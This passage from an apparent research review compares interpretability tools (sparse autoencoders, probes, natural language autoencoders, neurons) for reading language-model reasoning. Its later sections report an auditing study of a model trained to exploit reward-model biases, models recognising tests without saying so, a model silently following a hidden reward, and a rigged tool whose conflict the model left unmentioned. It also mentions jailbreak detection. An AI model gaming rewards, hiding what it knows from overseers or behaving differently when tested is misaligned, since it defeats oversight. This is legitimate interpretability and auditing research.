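A feature that appears to represent preeclampsia needs a similar check. Mentions of pregnancy and high blood pressure may activate it only because they often occur near the illness's name. Researchers could keep both findings in the text but attribute the high blood pressure to the patient's father. A feature that represents the patient's diagnosis should then activate much less, while one that responds to associated words should barely change. Researchers could also rewrite the original findings in everyday language,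 which should leave a diagnosis feature active.

### Features that predict mistakes without causing them

A feature can pass every test of wording and still have no effect on the answer. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (April 2026), Patel, Chen and colleagues looked for features linked to wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread probability over the four options.

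One study compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones, and uncertain right answers with confident right ones. It classed a feature as "pure incorrectness" if the feature was more active on the wrong answers in the first comparison but showed no significant increase with uncertainty in the second. It then set features to zero one at a time on the final token of the question. Of 137 such features in Llama, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy, and the average change was −0.03%. In Gemma, 42% of 195 features had no effect at all, and the average change was −0.01%.

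The method can find features that affect accuracy. Suppressing 55 Llama features linked to both errors and uncertainty raised accuracy on new questions from 61.9% to 63.0%, while suppressing random features gave 62.0%.

Some of the inert features may never have tracked errors. The researchers tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 active features with no connection to errors, at least 250 would pass by chance, and the study found 255 in Llama. Only 7.5% of these kept their label when the researchers used a looser definition of confidence. The features may still matter in written reasoning or at tokens other than the last. The study is therefore a good warning against treating a correlation as a cause, but it doesn't prove that a model detects its own errors and ignores them.

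In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026), Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues ran a similar test with stronger controls for wording. They asked Gemma 3 1B and 4B questions from eight datasets, using three prompt formats and several answer orders. Features predicted errors moderately well, with an AUROC of about 72%. The researchers then removed features whose activity depended heavily on the format, the position of the correct answer or the topic, and chose 55 of the rest for interventions.

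When Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed these features on the tokens of the question or its options, the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the strongest wrong answer changed by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random features. The interventions corrected only 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random features. In total, the interventions turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. The direction of the effect also varied across prompt formats and answer orders. They consider their findings consistent with those of Ma and colleagues.

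### When the right answer comes from the wrong route

An intervention can mislead even when it produces exactly the predicted answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. To illustrate it, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on prompts about Texas and −1 on prompts about California, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every real prompt, but later layers would output "Austin" if it rose to 1.

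A feature that gives equal weight to both numbers will seem to represent Texas, because its value is 0.71 on Texas prompts and −0.71 on California ones. If a researcher sets it to its Texas value on a California prompt, the activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model outputs "Austin". This output matches the feature's label, but the model never uses that route without the intervention. Interventions with very large multipliers, such as the −4 and 10 used to replace Texas with California in Gemma 2, are especially likely to produce activations that don't occur naturally.

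### Checks for a claim about reasoning

How much evidence a feature needs depends on the claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between describing a feature, predicting an outcome, identifying a mechanism and controlling a task. For the claim that a feature takes part in an inference, the following checks are reasonable:

1. The reasoning and comparison texts have the same topic, format and length, so that the inference is the main difference between them.
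2. The feature stays active when the usual words are missing and is inactive when only the words are present. Researchers report how often this happens on a fixed set of new texts, and people check that each paraphrase really keeps the inference.
3. A feature with a well-established meaning passes the same tests, which shows that the tests aren't impossible.
4. The feature is active while the model works out the answer itself, before the answer appears, and not only when it reads someone else's reasoning.
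5. The intervention changes only the feature. Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction also removes the reconstruction error. Adding only the difference to the original activation avoids this: *h*(new) = *h* + *D*(*f*(new) − *f*).
6. The new feature strengths are ones that occur on real prompts, and the effect is larger than that of random features that are active equally often and change the activation by the same amount.
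7. The answer changes to one that the researchers predicted in advance, on questions they didn't use to choose the feature, and the effect survives changes in prompt format and answer order.
8. If the feature fails, researchers test groups of related features before concluding that the model doesn't represent the step.

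## How sparse features compare with probes, neurons and text explanations

A researcher who wants to know whether a model has worked out "Texas" can train a probe on prompts about Texas and other states. An SAE takes far more compute to train, and it may split the concept across several features, absorb it into other features, or miss it. The extra compute makes sense if SAE features detect concepts better than a probe, or if they reveal concepts that nobody would have trained a probe to find.

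### Concepts chosen in advance

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma-2-9B's activation on the last token of each text. For the SAE method, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes. The baselines, including ordinary logistic regression, used the activation itself.

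One study tested whether adding the SAE method to five standard methods improved performance. For each task, it selected the method that did best on validation data and measured that method on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE method was selected for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the SAE method brought no average gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare. Overall, the SAE method beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets.

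The win rate rose to 19.6% when the SAE method used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. But the comparison was partly unfair, because the baselines still saw only the last token. When they could use every token too, the rate fell to 8.7%.

Some features were also narrower than they looked. One detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 99%, but its AUROC fell to 64% when the researchers translated the texts into French.

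In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for a more complex concept, whether a user's request is harmful. Their test included new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on these. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A set of about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes on the original activation, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

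Because of this and negative results from other groups, the team gave SAE research lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and some of the researchers later produced Gemma Scope 2.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering, using 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. One of the simplest baselines was the difference in means:

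*w* = average *h* (texts with the concept) − average *h* (texts without it)

The dot product of *w* with a new activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding *w* to the activation steers the model. A language model judge gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for how fluent it was, how well it followed the instruction and how well it included the concept. The benchmark combined these so that a failure on any one lowered the overall score.

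| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 92.9% | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 94.2% | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 69.5% | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 91.7% | 0.157 |
| Probe | 94.0% | 0.098 |

Much of the SAE's poor detection score came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues chose features using the same examples that the other methods learned from, the gap nearly disappeared. But these features steered no better, and the probe was even worse at steering despite being excellent at detection. Evidently, later layers don't always respond to a direction that reveals a concept.

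Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offered a partial rebuttal. They matched SAE features to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept features likely to affect the output. They also chose a steering strength for each feature. Their SAEs came close to the benchmark's score of 0.615 for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but remained behind prompting. They tested only the best-matching pairs of features and tags, so the result shows that some features steer well but doesn't show that an SAE has a good steering feature for any given concept.

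Prompting's lead in steering hardly matters for studying inference, because telling a model to mention Texas doesn't reveal whether it used Texas to reach Austin. The detection results are relevant because they mean that a probe or a difference in means is the better way to look for the bridge entity when it is obvious from the question.

### Concepts nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. Detection and steering both start from a concept the researcher has already named. They consider SAEs more useful for finding concepts the researcher doesn't yet know, such as what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

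Even the negative studies offer some support for this. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that repeatedly failed to match the labels in an established grammar dataset, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression could identify the same errors, but the researchers discovered this only after finding the errors with the SAE. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to notice that formatting, such as a closing bracket, revealed which of their prompts were harmful, though a simpler method might also have shown this.

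Finding flaws in a dataset is easier than finding the steps of an inference, because a flaw affects many examples and a step may appear on only one token. To find a step, the SAE must also have a feature for it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the result is a reason not to treat an SAE's features as a complete list.

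### Turning an activation into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) also look for concepts without a list of targets, but they describe an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic and published the method in May 2026. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study:

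1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation *h* takes the place of one token's vector. It writes a few short paragraphs about what the activation contains.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, reads this text and produces a new activation, *h*′.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make ‖*h* − *h*′‖² small.

For the last token of the Dallas prompt, the verbalizer might write that the text states a fact about Texas and that a capital's name should come next. If the description left out Texas, the reconstructor would be less able to rebuild the part of the activation that represents Texas.

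The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a discrete choice of words. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text that still reconstructed well. Both copies therefore start with a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and describes what a model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. An NLA typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance after the warm-up and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning.

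Earlier methods such as *LatentQA* train a model to answer questions about activations, which requires examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained such models and found that rewording a question could change the models' scores by about 10%. A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the activations relate to Texas, "yes" is a plausible guess, whereas an NLA can mention Texas without being given that hint.

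The researchers tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks in which they could predict what an activation should contain. Performance improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. To check for hidden codes in the explanations, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

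Researchers can also steer a model by editing an explanation. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't name any number, so it must have acted on something earlier than the choice of output. However, the model's behaviour was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

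### Beliefs that a model doesn't write down

The most prominent use of NLAs has been to look for evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. The model infers this from clues in the prompt and may not mention it in its chain of thought.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as test-aware if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that 16% of responses were test-aware by this measure in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations.

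Nobody can check these figures against what the model really believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect the belief. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations.

These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages are hard to interpret. They depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. The grader also counted remarks such as "consistent with swebench task format", and recognising a benchmark's style isn't quite the same as concluding that one is being tested. On a test involving blackmail, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than it appeared openly in the model's output, mainly because the sampled tokens missed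 those passages.

An auditing experiment that included SAEs tested discovery more directly. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its developers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned about these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, from fake documents describing a study at Oxford. An AI agent had to discover that the target was aware it was exploiting known errors in reward models.

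Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents succeeded with an SAE, but its training data had included the fake documents. This seriously limits the discovery argument because an SAE may have no feature for a concept that is rare in its own training data.

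The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the NLA started as a copy of the target and inherited its knowledge of the fake study. Some of its explanations may therefore have come from its own weights instead of the activation. However, explanations from NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which suggests that the choice of activation also affected the explanations. Even the best agents failed at least 85% of the time.

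### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For the poem "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they correctly suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", but they also quoted lines that weren't in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about its input were accurate 64% of the time for general themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for specific details. The NLA is least accurate on specific claims, such as those naming a bridge entity or a diagnosis.

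Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading text explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur on several tokens, because those claims were more often true. Researchers can check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true explanations. The robustness study trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with ordinary warm-up descriptions and one with deliberately false ones. They explained 70% and 68% of the variance, but only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's were plausible. After the warm-up, 21% of the first NLA's claims had been plausible, but reinforcement learning lowered that share.

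One explanation is that a few accurate words account for most of the reconstruction. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and an NLA that wrote only the paragraph about the final token still explained 67% of the variance. The model was small and the study used only a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, so the plausibility figures are probably worse than for larger NLAs. But the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA explained less variance than either of them (61%) and made far more accurate claims, which also suggests that reconstruction is a poor guide to accuracy.

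### Comparing text with features

NLAs are more expressive than SAEs. SAE features can show that "Texas" and "capital" are active together, while an NLA can produce a sentence describing the model as predicting the capital of Texas. In the preeclampsia case, an NLA's explanation might include the model's leading diagnosis and the reasons for it. An NLA could also pick up information that isn't stored along a single direction.

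An SAE is better for measurement because it always gives the same feature strengths for the same activation. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a rival explanation weakens after new evidence. An NLA can word its explanation differently each time, and whether it mentions a particular concept, such as an illness, depends partly on what else the explanation has to fit in.

The most important difference for studying inference is how much computation the tool itself can do. An SAE's encoder is a matrix followed by a threshold, while a verbalizer is a whole language model that can answer the Dallas question. If an activation contained only "Dallas" and "capital of the state", the verbalizer could infer "Texas" and report a step that the original model hadn't taken. A probe for Texas on the same activation would be a useful check. Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the explanation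 and steering with the difference would be less conclusive, because later layers might respond to California even if the activation had never contained Texas.

SAEs and NLAs both take a lot of compute to train. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA, which reads a single layer, took a day and a half on 16 H100s. The two differ more in the compute needed to use them. An SAE needs little more than one matrix multiplication per activation, while an NLA writes about 500 tokens. Explaining every token of a typical 3,900-token solution to a maths problem would therefore take almost 2 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

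### Studying neurons directly

Another option is not to train a second model. Researchers trained SAEs mainly because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which superposition would explain. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread this evidence.

He revisited the image model that contained the well-known neuron for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. When he made the model smaller, its neurons came to represent broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated ones.

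Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to neurons that grow related "offshoots" during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". In Qwen3-32B, a neuron can activate positively or negatively, and he estimates that about 90% of these "poles" have one main job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Part of the difference comes from better tools and different standards. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

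Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- **Sparsity.** Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
- **Detection.** Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, compared with random text.
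- **Simulation.** Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

They also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than their others.

These results are much stronger than most researchers would have expected in 2023, but each has a limit. Random text is an easy comparison because, for a Texas neuron, text about Texas only has to be distinguished from text about other subjects. The simulation covers strong activations, but an intermediate step could depend on weak ones. A small average loss can hide damage to reasoning, which Tigges and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

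Clear descriptions of neurons also don't prove that neurons are the model's natural units, because random combinations of neurons might be just as easy to describe. Tigges and colleagues therefore include such combinations, called random directions, as a baseline, but the percentages above are only for neurons.

If the case for neurons holds up, there is much less reason to use SAEs and transcoders to study MLPs. Neurons introduce no reconstruction error and don't depend on how a separate tool was trained. A path traced from Texas neurons to Austin neurons would also run through the model itself, rather than through a replacement that might skip a step. However, the residual stream has no neurons, so researchers would still need probes, SAEs or something similar to read what it contains at a given token. Even if each neuron has one job, a concept could still be spread over many neurons.

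### Choosing a tool

The best starting point depends on what a researcher already suspects about the inference.

| Question | Tool to start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model represented Texas by this layer? | Probe or difference in means | Later layers may not use what it finds |
| Which steps or explanations might the model be considering? | SAE, or an NLA on a few tokens | The SAE may lack the feature; the NLA may invent it |
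| Does one explanation weaken when another gains support? | SAE features for both, or two probes | The features may respond to associated words |
| Did Texas lead to Austin? | Attribution graph of transcoder features or neurons, followed by a swap | The graph may skip a step, or the swap may create an unnatural activation |
| Has the model drawn a conclusion it doesn't write down? | NLA | The verbalizer may have drawn the conclusion itself |
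| What did reasoning training change? | Crosscoder or transcoder adapter | A feature that seems new may be an old one |

Researchers can also use one tool to check another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the idea that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model was processing the question, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.
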